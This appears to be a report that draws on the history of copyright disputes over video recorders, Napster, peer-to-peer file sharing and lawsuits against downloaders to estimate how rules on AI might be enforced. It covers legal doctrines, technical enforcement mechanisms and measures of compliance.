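# What earlier settlements between rights holders and new technologies predict about enforcing rules on AI

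## The question, the legal terms and three ways to measure enforcement

Copyright gives rights holders, meaning authors and the people or companies that acquire their rights, control over the copying of books, music, films, software and other creative works. For more than a century, new technologies have made those works cheaper to copy or transmit, including the piano roll, the phonograph, radio, the photocopier, the video recorder and internet file sharing. The latest is generative AI, software that companies train on huge collections of existing works to produce text, images or music. Each technology set rights holders against the people who built or used it. Pamela Samuelson (2025), in *Generative AI*, a talk on copyright politics, recalled that in 1982 David Ladd, then head of the US Copyright Office, warned that copyright was under stress and under attack. He was referring to library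 photocopiers, video recorders and the home taping of music.

Most of these conflicts reached a settlement, meaning a judgment, statute, contract or private scheme that ended the dispute. A deal that ends a single court case is called a lawsuit settlement here, because the wider conflict may continue. Lawmakers are now writing rules for AI, but those rules are too new to show how well they will hold. The older conflicts offer a reference class, a set of past cases from which to estimate how a new one will turn out. This report uses them to estimate how soon a rule for a new technology is settled, whether technical mechanisms carry it out, and who obeys it.

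Copyright has one enforcement advantage over many rules on AI, because copyright owners have money at stake and so look for violations and pay for lawsuits. Where enforcement failed despite their efforts, there is little reason to expect better enforcement of AI rules that have no such party behind them.

### The legal terms

This report uses mostly American legal terms because American courts decided most of the leading cases. Copyright arises automatically once an author fixes an original work in a lasting form, such as on paper, on tape or in a digital file. Only the copyright owner may then reproduce, adapt, distribute, publicly perform or publicly display the work, or allow others to do so. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Copyright basics* lists these as the owner's exclusive rights. The owner of the copyright in a novel about a shipwreck can stop a printer from selling copies,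 a studio from filming the story and a theatre from staging it. Copyright does not protect ideas, so anyone may write a different novel about a shipwreck.

Fair use is the US rule that permits some copying without permission. Judges apply it case by case and weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; how much of it was copied; and the effect on the work's market. A newspaper critic who quotes two paragraphs of a novel in a review can rely on fair use, because the statute lists criticism as a typical fair purpose, the extract is short, and nobody buys the review in place of the book. Other cases are harder to predict. A court let librarians at the National Institutes of Health photocopy journal articles for researchers, but the oil company Texaco lost when its own scientists did much the same. Samuelson attributes the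 difference to a clearing house that had begun to sell licences for such copies. Fair use gives no firm answer in advance, which is one reason disputes over new technologies spend years in court.

Someone who copies without permission or a defence, such as a student who uploads an album for strangers to download, bears direct liability. Secondary liability is legal responsibility for someone else's infringement. Rights holders care about it because pursuing infringers one by one "does little to stem the tide", as the Supreme Court justices put it in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). They turn instead to an intermediary, a company through which other people's copying passes, such as a platform, an internet provider or a device maker.

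Vicarious liability, one of two forms of secondary liability, falls on someone who profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise it, even without knowing of the particular act. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives the example of courts applying it to the owner of an entertainment venue where musicians played songs without permission. The internet provider Cox was not vicariously liable because its subscribers paid the same flat monthly fee whatever they did online.

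Contributory liability depends on intent, and since the Cox ruling a rights holder can prove intent in only two ways. The first is to show that the defendant actively encouraged infringement, known as inducement, as when a shop advertises its copying machine as the way to get free textbooks. The second is to show that the product has no substantial lawful use. A shopkeeper who sells ordinary recorders is not liable just because he knows some customers will pirate films. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to these two theories, since earlier decisions had left room for others, such as aiding and abetting.

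A copyright owner can claim statutory damages without proving any loss. Congress set them at $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringer acted wilfully. Someone who shares twenty songs therefore risks at least $15,000, and up to $3 million for wilful infringement. To claim these damages, the owner must have registered the work within three months of publication or before the infringement began. Because damages are counted per work, a large intermediary can owe far more. The Cox case involved 10,017 works, which put the maximum at about $1.5 billion, and the jury awarded $1 billion.

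In 1998, Congress gave online services a way to avoid that risk in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Its safe harbour protects a service from damages for its users' infringement if the service meets certain conditions. *Section 512 of Title 17*, from the U.S. Copyright Office, explains them. If a photographer finds her picture on a web forum, for example, she can send the operator a notice that identifies the picture and where it is. The operator must quickly take it down and tell the member who posted it. If that member files a counter-notice, the operator puts the picture back after ten to fourteen business days, unless the photographer has gone to court. Operators must also close the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Internet providers that only carry traffic don't need a takedown system, but the rule on repeat infringers applies to them too.

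No law requires a service to meet these conditions. A service that ignores them loses the protection, but the Supreme Court stressed in 2026 that this loss does not by itself make the service liable. Services therefore have only as much reason to comply as they have to fear liability without the protection.

A licence is permission to use a work, usually for payment, and ordinarily the owner can refuse it. Under a compulsory licence the owner cannot refuse, because Congress lets anyone use the work on fixed terms. For example, a band can record its own version of a published song without the songwriter's consent. According to the University of Oregon's *Mechanical Rights*, the band must make a new recording instead of duplicating an old one, give notice no later than thirty days after making and distributing it, and pay royalties every month. A blanket licence covers a whole catalogue at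 once, and a collecting body usually handles the payments. Since 2021, music streaming services in the United States have been able to take a single compulsory blanket licence for compositions instead of clearing them song by song.

Settlements have tended to take one of these forms, and the preferred form has changed over time. In *Copyright's Communications Policy*, Tim Wu (2004) found that the typical fight from 1900 to 1976 was between an established distributor and a newcomer, such as sheet-music publishers and the makers of early record players. Those fights produced compulsory licences. After 1976 the challenge came from ordinary people copying at home with tools sold by technology companies. Congress and the courts responded with safe harbours for the companies and anti-piracy rules for the users.

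### Locks, recognition and requests

Rights holders have used three kinds of technical mechanism to carry out such rules: locks on copies, systems that recognize copies, and requests addressed to machines.

Copy protection, or DRM (digital rights management), uses encryption or device rules to limit what a buyer can do with a copy, as with an e-book that opens only in the seller's app. It works without anyone monitoring buyers, so long as device makers build their products to respect it and nobody breaks it. But one person who breaks it can pass an unlocked copy to everyone else. The copyright industries therefore wanted a law to back it up, and they got one in 1998, when the DMCA also introduced what Samuelson calls very broad rules against tampering with protection measures.

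Content recognition identifies unaltered copies as they pass through an intermediary. *How Long Does It Take for Copyright Law to Catch Up* (Bill Rosenblatt and Howie Singer, 2026) describes the process behind Content ID, YouTube's system. A record label gives the service its catalogue, and the service computes a fingerprint of each recording, a numerical summary designed to survive noise, distortion and changes of file format. When a user uploads a video, the service fingerprints that too and searches its database for a match. If it finds one, it can block the video, or run advertising beside it and share the revenue with the label. The match identifies only the recording, so the software cannot tell a fan's tribute from a clip that disparages the artist. It also misses any copy that doesn't pass through the service.

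An opt-out signal is a request written for machines to read. The best-known is robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically, for search engines among others) should leave alone. A recipe site might use it to keep its members' pages out of search results. The file is easy to publish but doesn't block crawlers. It works only if a crawler's operator writes software that reads it and chooses to comply, whether out of goodwill or because of legal or commercial pressure.

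### Three measures

Comparing settlements requires knowing how many years passed before the law stopped changing, what share of regulated parties comply, and whether money reaches rights holders.

Rosenblatt and Singer, who timed six music technologies, count the years from when a technology becomes a mass medium, which may be years after its invention, to the last court decision or statute that meaningfully changed the law. They don't count failed bills. The weakness of this method is that an end date can be identified only in hindsight. Napster brought file sharing to a mass public in 1999, and the Supreme Court was still changing internet providers' liability for it in 2026.

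The compliance rate depends on which group is counted. The same rule may bind millions of users, the platforms they use and a handful of device makers, and one group can obey almost completely while another hardly obeys at all. The rate also depends on how much the rule demands. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that recording a television programme at home to watch it later was fair use, so households that had been possible infringers became law-abiding without changing their habits.

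Rights holders can receive money as damages, royalties, a levy on equipment or a share of advertising revenue. Damages awarded by a jury may never be paid. An appeals court vacated the jury's $1 billion award against Cox, and the Supreme Court then overturned the remaining finding of liability. Money paid to rights holders may not reach artists, since the owner of a recording is often a record company.

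These measures can give different results because different people control them. Judges and legislators can end legal uncertainty without changing what anyone does at home, and a company can obey a rule that brings very little to the people it was meant to help. In 1992 Congress settled a fight over digital tape recorders with the Audio Home Recording Act, which allowed non-commercial home copying and put a levy on the equipment to compensate copyright owners. Computer companies had lobbied to keep hard drives out of the law, and copying moved to devices the levy did not cover, so manufacturers could comply fully while the levy raised little money.

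The measures give a different mix of results for the safe harbours. The law is stable because attempts to rewrite it have failed, and takedown procedures are routine at the large platforms. Yet the Copyright Office concluded in its *Section 512 Study* that the system had become unbalanced, and record companies still complain of a "value gap", by which they mean that services built on users' uploads, such as YouTube, pay them much less than services such as Spotify, which use only licensed music.

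Compliance is the hardest of the three to observe, as the Cox case shows. Over roughly two years MarkMonitor, a firm that Sony and other record companies had hired, sent Cox 163,148 notices that linked infringement to subscribers' internet addresses. Cox responded with warnings, then suspensions, and after thirteen notices a subscriber faced termination. Cox told the Supreme Court that this system ended 98% of identified infringement. Sony pointed out that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in the period, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Both statements can be true. The 98% covers only infringement that MarkMonitor's software could detect, and the notices would stop whether a subscriber gave up piracy or moved to a channel the software did not monitor.

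Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose that 1,000 people copy illegally and a monitor can see 400 of them. Warnings go out, and 98% of the 400, or 392 people, vanish from the record. Observed compliance is 98%. If the 600 unseen copiers carry on, the true share who stopped is 39%, and if a quarter of the 392 have only switched to a hidden route, it falls to 29%. In general,

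true compliance = d × c × (1 − m) + (1 − d) × u

where d is the share of violators whom the monitor sees, c the share of those who drop out of the record, m the share of the dropouts who moved elsewhere instead of stopping, and u the share of unseen violators who stop anyway. An observer reports c. That figure is right if nobody moved and the unseen stopped at the same rate as the seen, which is unlikely, because warnings never reach the unseen and some of them are hiding precisely in order to continue.

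Notice counts can also overstate repeat copying, because a notice points to an account, and everyone in a household, a coffee shop or a dormitory may share one. According to Samuelson, the overwhelming majority of the Cox accounts with three or more notices belonged to institutions such as hospitals, so a long run of notices may reflect many people who each copied once. A provider's records can help correct that mistake, but they cannot show copying that the monitor missed, which has to be estimated from other sources. The Office of Technology Assessment, then a research arm of Congress, studied home taping, which left no trace with any intermediary, and found that four in ten Americans taped music.

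## Video recorders: home copying made lawful, 1975 to 1998

Sony began selling the Betamax, a home video recorder, in the United States in November 1975, according to Wallace (1984), in *Copyright Law*, a briefing for Congress. Its built-in television tuner let a family watch one channel while recording another, and its timer could start a recording when nobody was home. Sony had made recorders before, but two owners later testified that the Betamax was the first they could afford. By 1979 a machine cost about $875 to $1,000 and a three-hour tape about $21. Viewers could now keep copies of the work that film studios licensed to television, and it was not settled until 1984 whether this was legal.

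### The lawsuit, 1976 to 1984

Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony, four retailers and Sony's advertising agency in 1976. They argued that people who taped films and series off the air were infringing copyright and that Sony was liable for selling them the recorders. They asked for damages, Sony's profits and an order to stop the recorders being made and sold. They evidently did not want to fight their own viewers, since the only home user they named, William Griffiths, was a client of their law firm who had agreed to be a defendant. They waived any claim for damages against him.

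Ferguson (1979) decided *Universal City Studios v. Sony Corp. of America* after a five-week trial. Both sides had surveyed video recorder owners by telephone in the summer of 1978. In the studios' survey, 75.4% of owners used the machine at least half the time for "time-shifting", or recording a programme to watch later and then erasing it. In Sony's survey, 96% had recorded something they would otherwise have missed. Owners also kept tapes, and the studios' interviewees had an average of nearly 32 cassettes each.

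The studios conceded that they had not yet lost any money to home taping. Disney's profits had risen for eleven years in a row, and Universal's cinema division had its best year ever in 1978. Studio executives predicted that taping would make reruns less appealing and break up the live audience, but none could say when the damage would start or how many recorders it would take to cause it. Ferguson ruled that home taping was lawful, that Sony would not be liable even if it were unlawful, and that an injunction would be wrong in either case.

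The studios won the appeal on 19 October 1981. Kilkenny (1981), in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Sony Corporation of America*, reasoned that Congress had given copyright owners control over all reproduction except where the statute listed an exception, and no exception covered home video. Kilkenny also found that taping was not fair use, because that doctrine had traditionally protected "productive" uses, in which a second author makes something new from the first author's work. Someone who tapes a film to watch it uses it for its ordinary purpose. The appeals court held Sony liable and returned the case to Ferguson to choose a remedy, suggesting that a continuing royalty might work better than a ban.

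The Supreme Court heard the case in January 1983, did not decide it that term, and ordered a second argument for October. On 17 January 1984 it reversed the appeals court by five votes to four.

### The two holdings and the dissent

The Copyright Act did not specify when the seller of a copying machine is liable for its buyers' infringement, so Stevens (1984), writing for the majority in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios*, borrowed a rule from patent law. For its seller to avoid liability, a product "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Otherwise, Stevens argued, a copyright owner would gain control over the sale of a machine that copyright does not cover.

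The Betamax passed this test because time-shifting was lawful both with permission and, as fair use, without it. Many broadcasters did not object to it, and representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey testified that they did not either. The two studios together supplied well below 10% of television programming, so a ruling in their favour would have overridden the wishes of those who allowed copying. Time-shifting without permission was fair use because it was private and non-commercial, and the viewer had been invited to watch the whole programme free of charge. To defeat that defence, the studios had to show that some harm was likely, and they could not. Stevens did not decide whether a Betamax owner could build a permanent library of taped films.

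Justice Harry Blackmun, for the four dissenters, disputed both holdings. On fair use, he agreed with the appeals court that the doctrine existed for productive uses, and pointed out that owners copied entire works, more than 80% of them entertainment. The statute also required judges to consider the *potential* market. People who paid for recorders and tapes to watch at a convenient hour would presumably have paid the copyright owners something too, but all of that money went to Sony. On this reasoning, the studios were worse off even if their income had not fallen.

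Blackmun thought the test for machines excluded almost nothing, since any competent manufacturer could show that a copying device was *capable* of lawful use. He would have sent the case back for a finding on what share of actual recording was lawful, which Ferguson had declined to make. Liability need not have led to a ban. A court could have ordered a royalty, or Sony might have built a recorder that let broadcasters jam the taping of particular programmes.

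Much of the disagreement was over who should bear the risk when future harm was uncertain. Stevens required the studios to prove probable harm, while Blackmun thought a reasonable possibility of harm was enough when the copying produced nothing new. People had so little experience with the machine that whichever side had to prove its effects was likely to lose. The majority's test later protected makers of many other devices, although later courts narrowed it for sellers who encourage infringement.

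### Why a ban was out of reach

When the appeals court ruled in 1981 that home taping infringed copyright, about 3 million Americans owned video recorders, or roughly one television household in 25. By the time the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 27 months later, ownership had nearly tripled to eight or nine million homes, about one in ten. This suggests that legal doubt alone did not put buyers off. It is not a clean test of whether people would have obeyed a ban, because no court had ordered anyone to stop and the Supreme Court had agreed to review the case.

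An injunction against Sony would have stopped future sales of one brand but left the machines already in homes untouched. By 1978, numerous other companies were selling recorders too, according to *Copyright Gone with the Betamax*, a law review note written while the case was pending. The studios proposed technical changes as alternatives, but Ferguson doubted that they would work. If Sony removed the tuner, customers could buy one separately. A system for jamming the recording of copyrighted programmes would need the cooperation of broadcasters, producers and perhaps the Federal Communications Commission, none of which Sony controlled.

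Sony had also tried to discourage unauthorised copying. Its older recorders carried a small plate saying that they were not for recording copyrighted works, and page 17 of the Betamax instruction booklet warned that unauthorised taping might be illegal. Marc Wielage, a video salesman who owned about 340 tapes, had looked into the law and was unsure about it, but he told the court that the warning made no difference to him. He was only one enthusiast, but buyers found the booklet in a sealed box after they had paid, when a warning was less likely to dissuade them.

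In May 1984 Wallace reported a general consensus in Washington that people should be free to tape at home. People still disagreed about whether copyright owners should be paid for it.

### The levy Congress refused

Within two days of the 1981 appeal ruling, Senator Dennis DeConcini and Representative Stanford Parris had introduced bills to exempt private video recording from copyright liability. That December Senator Charles Mathias proposed keeping the exemption but requiring manufacturers to pay a royalty on every video recorder and blank tape they sold. A federal body, the Copyright Royalty Tribunal, would set the rate and divide the money among copyright owners. Representative Don Edwards introduced a House bill in February 1982, and its sponsors soon extended it to audio recorders.

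Jack Valenti, president of the Motion Picture Association of America, testified for the House bill on 12 April 1982. The bill would have made home taping legal in return for a levy, and would have required the copyright owner's permission before anyone could rent out recorded films. Valenti compared the video recorder's effect on film producers to that of the Boston Strangler, a serial killer, on a woman alone at home, and said the film industry would "bleed and bleed and hemorrhage". *Valenti's "Boston Strangler" Testimony*, an online post by Schoen that helped to make the speech famous, wrongly presents it as an argument for making the machine illegal.

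The bill's opponents argued that there was no harm to compensate. Charles Ferris, a lawyer for the Home Recording Rights Coalition, pointed to Ferguson's finding that the studios had suffered none. Eugene Kummel, the chairman of a large advertising agency, said most viewers would not cut out the commercials, so advertisers would keep paying for audiences that included people who taped. Nina Cornell, an economist, warned that collecting and distributing the money would require a new and costly regulatory programme.

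Legislators and lobbyists on both sides expected some law to pass before that Congress ended, but none did. Mathias and Edwards tried again in 1983 with a version that left the levy rate to private negotiation, backed by binding arbitration, but that failed too. The levy had always been part of a bargain that would give home tapers immunity and copyright owners an income. Once the Supreme Court had given time-shifters immunity without requiring any payment, the studios had little left to offer. Blackmun had foreseen that the ruling would give Congress little reason to act.

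Valenti's forecast of ruin was wrong. Americans spent $4.4 billion on buying and renting video tapes in 1986, against $3.8 billion on cinema tickets, according to Film Fetish, a film website. These totals overstate what reached the studios, because shops kept part of the tape money. Even so, within five years of the testimony the recorder had created a second market larger than the box office. Valenti had treated the recorder as a device for taping broadcasts, but it also played the cassettes that studios released, so every household that bought one became a possible customer.

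The figures do not refute Blackmun's argument that a copyright owner could lose a payment it was entitled to and still be better off. A levy might have added to the studios' income without slowing recorder sales. It is harder to say what the rental clause would have done. Video shops did not need the studios' permission to rent out cassettes they had bought. If each studio had been able to refuse or set its own terms, the rental business might have grown more slowly.

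### The levies Europe adopted

Several European countries chose the payment scheme that Congress had turned down. West Germany came first, and its reasons resemble the American ones. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, wanted makers of audio tape recorders to have shops check customers' identities. West Germany's highest civil court rejected this in 1964 because policing private copying would have meant intruding into people's homes. The copyright act of 1965 instead allowed private copying and put a levy on recording equipment, and a reform in 1985 extended the levy to blank tapes. Austria had introduced a levy on blank tapes in 1980, and France adopted one in 1985. Britain's government proposed a levy on audio tape but dropped the idea before the copyright act of 1988.

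Levies are easy to enforce because only manufacturers and importers have to pay them, and these are few and easy to find. Nobody has to monitor what households record. But the charges only loosely match copying. The levy on a tape is the same whether the buyer films a birthday party or copies a film, and since no record exists of what people taped, collecting societies have to share out the proceeds using surveys and formulas. A levy also does nothing to reduce copying, so it suits lawmakers who have already given up on preventing it.

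The United States adopted such a levy only once, in 1992, on digital audio recorders. *The Past is Prologue* (Peters, 2025) calls its royalties nominal compared with Europe's.

### Macrovision and the 1998 mandate

The Supreme Court's ruling concerned broadcasts and did not help the studios with another kind of copying, which grew along with the rental shops. Anyone with access to two recorders could rent a film, play it on one and copy it on the other. Macrovision, an American company, developed a signal to spoil such copies, and from the mid-1980s studios paid to put it on many of their prerecorded cassettes.

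Viewers never see the short gaps between pictures in a video signal, and Macrovision added false, very bright pulses there. A recorder's automatic gain control, the circuit that sets the recording level, measures the strength of the incoming signal during those gaps. The pulses made the circuit measure the signal as much too strong and turn it down, so the copy came out dark or kept changing in brightness. Most television sets did not react to the pulses like this, so the original cassette played normally.

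The pulses prevented clean copies only if the second recorder had a gain control that responded to them. Most recorders using VHS, Betamax's successful rival, did respond, but many Betamax machines and some older VHS models did not. Electronics companies also sold small boxes, often advertised as picture stabilisers, that removed the pulses before they reached the recorder. For more than a decade, no law stopped manufacturers from designing recorders that did not respond to the pulses.

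Congress closed that last gap with the DMCA in 1998. From April 2000, new VHS recorders sold in the United States had to respond to the signal. The act's rules against tampering with copy protection also put sellers of stabilisers at legal risk. In return, Congress let copyright owners use the signal on prerecorded cassettes and pay-per-view programmes, but not on ordinary free broadcasts. Congress had adopted something like the jamming system that Blackmun imagined in 1984, but did not let it block the time-shifting that the majority had declared lawful.

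Nobody knows how many copies Macrovision prevented. The studios kept paying for it, which suggests they thought it discouraged casual copying by people who rented films, but it could not stop anyone willing to buy a stabiliser. The mandate was easy to enforce because it applied to a limited number of manufacturers whose products anyone could test, but it came late. It covered only new machines, not the tens of millions of recorders Americans already owned, and DVD players had reached American shops the year before Congress acted.

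## File sharing: suing the services, the users and the internet providers

A family that taped a film in 1984 made one copy, which rarely went further than a friend's house. By 1999 a family could offer a song to millions of strangers, each of whom could pass it on. According to Rosenblatt and Singer, the MP3 format had cut the data on a CD by as much as 90%, so an ordinary telephone line could carry a three-minute song in seven or eight minutes. Record companies sued the file-sharing services, then their users, and finally the internet providers. European governments also introduced warning letters and website blocking. Economists have studied the effects of several of these measures, so the evidence on compliance is better than it is for home taping.

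### Napster and the filter that had to be perfect

Sharing MP3 files took some technical skill until Shawn Fanning launched Napster in June 1999. *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, describes how the service worked. Users installed free software and put MP3 files in a folder. While a user was online, the software sent the names of those files, but not the music, to Napster's servers, which kept an index of the files currently available. When someone searched for a title or artist, the server looked for those words in the file names and returned the internet address of a computer that held the song. The two users' computers then transferred the file directly.

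Record companies sued Napster in December 1999. In July 2000 the trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ordered Napster to stop its users from trading the companies' music. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, then upheld most of the order in February 2001. The judges accepted that up to 87% of the files on Napster might be copyrighted. Napster argued that its users were making fair use of the music, since some sampled songs before buying them and others downloaded music they already owned on CD. The judges rejected both arguments. A song listed on Napster became available to millions of people, whereas Betamax owners had mostly watched their recordings at home.

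The Betamax rule, which covers products capable of substantial lawful use, did not protect Napster either. The judges agreed that they could not infer knowledge of infringement from the system's design alone. But the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade body, had told Napster about more than 12,000 infringing files, and the songs were still available. Sean Parker, Napster's co-founder, had also written that the company needed to remain ignorant of users' real names "since they are exchanging pirated music". Because Napster knew about the infringement and failed to act, it was probably a contributory infringer. It was probably vicariously liable too, because more music attracted more users and Napster could have removed files and users from its system. The ruling was preliminary, but the case never reached a full trial.

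The appeals court told Patel to limit her order to works the companies had identified. Under the new order of March 2001, the companies had to give Napster the artist, the title and at least one matching file name. Napster then had three business days to block the song, according to The Vindicator's *Judge orders Napster to block access to copyrighted songs*. In a compliance report, Napster (2001) told the court that it had blocked about 87,000 artist-title pairs between 16 March and 2 April. But the filter only compared text, so a misspelled name could get past it. On 10 April Patel called the situation "disgraceful", according to the trade site Hits Daily Double, and told Napster to find a way to block any song its users could find.

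Napster then turned to content recognition, which does not depend on file names. It suspended transfers around the start of July to install the new filter and correct its faults. On 11 July Patel refused to let transfers resume, although the filter now blocked 99.4% of the songs it was meant to block, according to Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?*. Napster's lawyer, Steven Cohen, said that the music industry's monitors had found only 174 copyrighted titles among 950,000 files, an error rate of about 0.02%. That is lower than the 0.6% of songs the filter missed, partly because the 950,000 included files that nobody had asked Napster to block.

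Russell Frackman, for the music companies, replied that even one unauthorised song could reach millions of people. This is a serious objection to any filter on a file-sharing network. If 1,000 people offer the same hit and the filter blocks 99.4% of the copies, six remain, and a searcher needs only one. Patel wanted Napster "to get it down to zero". The Ninth Circuit upheld her order in *A&M Records v. Napster* (2002) but interpreted it less strictly. Napster had to do everything feasible to block the songs the companies had identified, and Patel had found that it could still do more. The appeals court had suspended the shutdown during the appeal, but Napster never resumed its free service.

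Napster hoped to use its tens of millions of users to win licences from the record companies. In *On the Devolution of Copyright Scholarship* (2025), the law professor Peter Menell argues that this plan could not have worked, because Napster would have had to charge its users to pay for the licences, and free copycat services would then have entered the market.

### Networks without an index

The Napster ruling gave programmers a reason to build systems that nobody could police. Fred von Lohmann of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, advised developers to build "plausible deniability" into their products, leave some functions to other companies, and offer no customer support. Menell, who filed a brief against the later services, calls the advice cynical. But it followed from the Napster ruling, which depended on what the company knew and could control.

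Aimster, a service that started while Napster was still running, kept a central index but encrypted its users' transfers so that it could not see what they copied. In 2003 Judge Richard Posner, of the federal appeals court in Chicago, warned that wilful blindness could count as knowledge and upheld the order against Aimster. The service closed soon afterwards.

Grokster, Morpheus and Kazaa did not keep a company index of files. Grokster's software stored lists of files on some users' own computers ("supernodes"), while Morpheus passed each search request from one user's computer to the next. Searching was less efficient than on Napster, but a court could no longer order the company to switch off or filter the network. The law professor Tyler Ochoa points out in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the companies had no control over the software once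 they had distributed it. Some owners also moved to places where they were harder to pursue in court. Kazaa's parent company was registered in Vanuatu, and Grokster was based on the Caribbean island of Nevis.

The new design also worked in court for a time. Judges had sided with the copyright owners in nearly all the earlier cases, according to the Congressional Research Service, but in 2004 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the Betamax rule protected Grokster and StreamCast, the company behind Morpheus. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in June 2005. Justice David Souter wrote in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* that the Betamax rule does not protect a company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement.

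The justices inferred that aim from three kinds of evidence. Both companies had courted former Napster users, neither had tried to develop a filter, and both earned more from advertising as people used the software more. The Court added that failing to filter would not have been enough without other evidence of intent. The scale of copying was not in serious dispute. A study for the film studios found that nearly 90% of the files on offer were copyrighted, according to Mondaq's *Analysis of the US Supreme Court's Grokster Decision*. The justices noted that people had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software, in a passage of the opinion reproduced by MIT OpenCourseWare.

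After the ruling, many companies closed. Grokster shut down in November 2005 and accepted a $50 million judgment, and in 2006 Kazaa's owner agreed to pay the record companies more than $100 million. The RIAA sent letters telling several other services to stop, and most did. iMesh, which had already settled a lawsuit, complied and stayed open. It installed audio fingerprinting software, blocked the songs the software recognised, and offered copy-protected versions for 99 cents each. Rosenblatt and Singer report that the new service was never very popular.

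LimeWire refused to close, and the major labels sued it in 2006. In October 2010 Judge Kimba Wood ordered it to disable its software, and in May 2011 it agreed to pay the labels $105 million. The NPD Group, a market research firm, found through surveys that 9% of American internet users used file-sharing networks for music in the last quarter of 2010, down from 16% three years earlier. LimeWire had been shut for only about two months of those three years, so its closure can explain only part of the fall. Some of its users immediately switched to FrostWire, a program built from LimeWire's published code. Among people who still shared music, the proportion using FrostWire rose from 10% to 21% in a single quarter.

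Others used BitTorrent, which breaks a file into pieces that downloaders exchange until each has a complete copy. Any programmer can build this method into software, so shutting down one company could not end it. BitTorrent took more skill to use than Napster or LimeWire, and by 2010 streaming was starting to give people another way to hear music. American courts had established that businesses built on file sharing were unlawful, and the best-known ones had closed, but anyone determined to copy files still could.

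### Suing the users

In September 2003 the RIAA's member companies sued 261 people for sharing music. Their investigators could join a network like any other user and see which songs a computer offered, along with its internet address, but only the internet provider knew whose address it was. The DMCA lets copyright owners demand an infringer's name from a service without first suing, but a federal appeals court ruled in December 2003 that this did not apply to providers that only carried traffic. After that, the companies sued unnamed defendants and asked judges to order the providers to identify them.

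By the end of 2008 the companies had sued or threatened about 35,000 people, most of whom paid between $3,000 and $5,000 to settle. For someone who had shared a few dozen songs, that was far less than the minimum statutory damages of $750 per song, even before legal fees. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman accused of sharing songs on Kazaa, refused to pay and became the first defendant to take her case to a jury. Three juries considered her case, each ruling on the same 24 songs.

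| Trial | Jury's award | Per song | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | $222,000 | $9,250 | The judge ordered a new trial because he had wrongly told the jury that offering a song was enough, even if nobody downloaded it |
| June 2009 | $1,920,000 | $80,000 | The judge cut the award to $54,000, and the companies chose a new trial on damages |
| November 2010 | $1,500,000 | $62,500 | The judge again cut it to $54,000, but an appeals court restored the original $222,000 in 2012 |

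Thomas-Rasset said she could not pay. Joel Tenenbaum, a student in Boston, also went to trial, and a jury awarded $675,000 against him for 30 songs. The juries applied a law that Congress had made harsher in 1999, the year Napster appeared, partly because many infringers did not take the existing penalties seriously.

Few downloaders were likely to face such a penalty. Interviews in the spring of 2003 suggested that about 35 million Americans downloaded music. If the companies pursued 35,000 of them over five years, the chance of being caught was about one in a thousand. At a typical payment of $4,000, that averaged about $4 per downloader, less than the price of a CD. Frightening verdicts may have made the risk feel larger. Jennifer Pariser, a lawyer for one of the labels, testified at the first Thomas-Rasset trial that the campaign lost money.

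Americans reacted to the lawsuits at first. *The Impact of Recording Industry Suits Against Music File Swappers* (Pew Internet Project, 2004) found that the share of internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in the spring of 2003 to 14% in November and December. That probably overstates the change, because people who had just read about the lawsuits had a reason to deny downloading. Figures Pew obtained from comScore, which tracks what people do on their computers, showed a much smaller fall of 15% in the number of Kazaa users over the year to November 2003. By early 2005 the share who told Pew they downloaded music had recovered to 22%, although some were now using paid services such as Apple's iTunes store.

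Measurements of internet traffic showed no fall in file sharing. Karagiannis and colleagues (2004), in *Is P2P dying or just hiding?*, examined data crossing the main links of a large network provider. Earlier counts had identified file sharing by the numbered port, or channel, that each program normally used, but newer programs could switch ports. The researchers instead searched the data itself for strings of characters that identified file-sharing programs, and found that file sharing's share of traffic had never declined. They measured the volume of data, much of which came from films and software, so the number of people sharing music could have fallen while traffic grew.

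Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity*, tracked more than 2,000 individual users. Those who offered the most songs cut back sharply after the RIAA's threats, which fits a fear of being sued, since the companies were looking for uploaders. But plenty of music remained available. A file-sharing network can lose many of its largest suppliers and still offer nearly everything, as long as a few people keep sharing each song.

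### Raising the risk of getting caught

The record companies gave up mass lawsuits in December 2008 and sought help from internet providers, which could link an address to a customer at little cost. Sweden passed a law to make identification easier. From 1 April 2009, a rights holder with evidence of infringement could ask a court to order a provider to reveal who was behind an internet address.

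In *Piracy and Music Sales*, Adermon and Liang (2014) estimated the effect of Sweden's reform by comparing changes there with changes in Norway and Finland, where the law had stayed the same (a difference-in-differences method). In the first six months, Swedish internet traffic was an estimated 16% lower, and music sales 36% higher, than they would have been without the reform. The traffic figure covers all internet use, so file sharing itself must have fallen by a larger percentage. If it made up half of all traffic, it would have fallen by about a third.

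Both effects had almost disappeared after six months. Adermon and Liang attribute this to weak enforcement. Rights holders brought few cases, and some providers, including Bahnhof and Tele2, began deleting the records that would have identified their customers. Swedes seem to have reacted to the risk of legal action they expected, then adjusted when it did not materialise. An earlier version of the study found no significant effect on DVD sales or cinema tickets, so the brief gain seems to have been limited to music.

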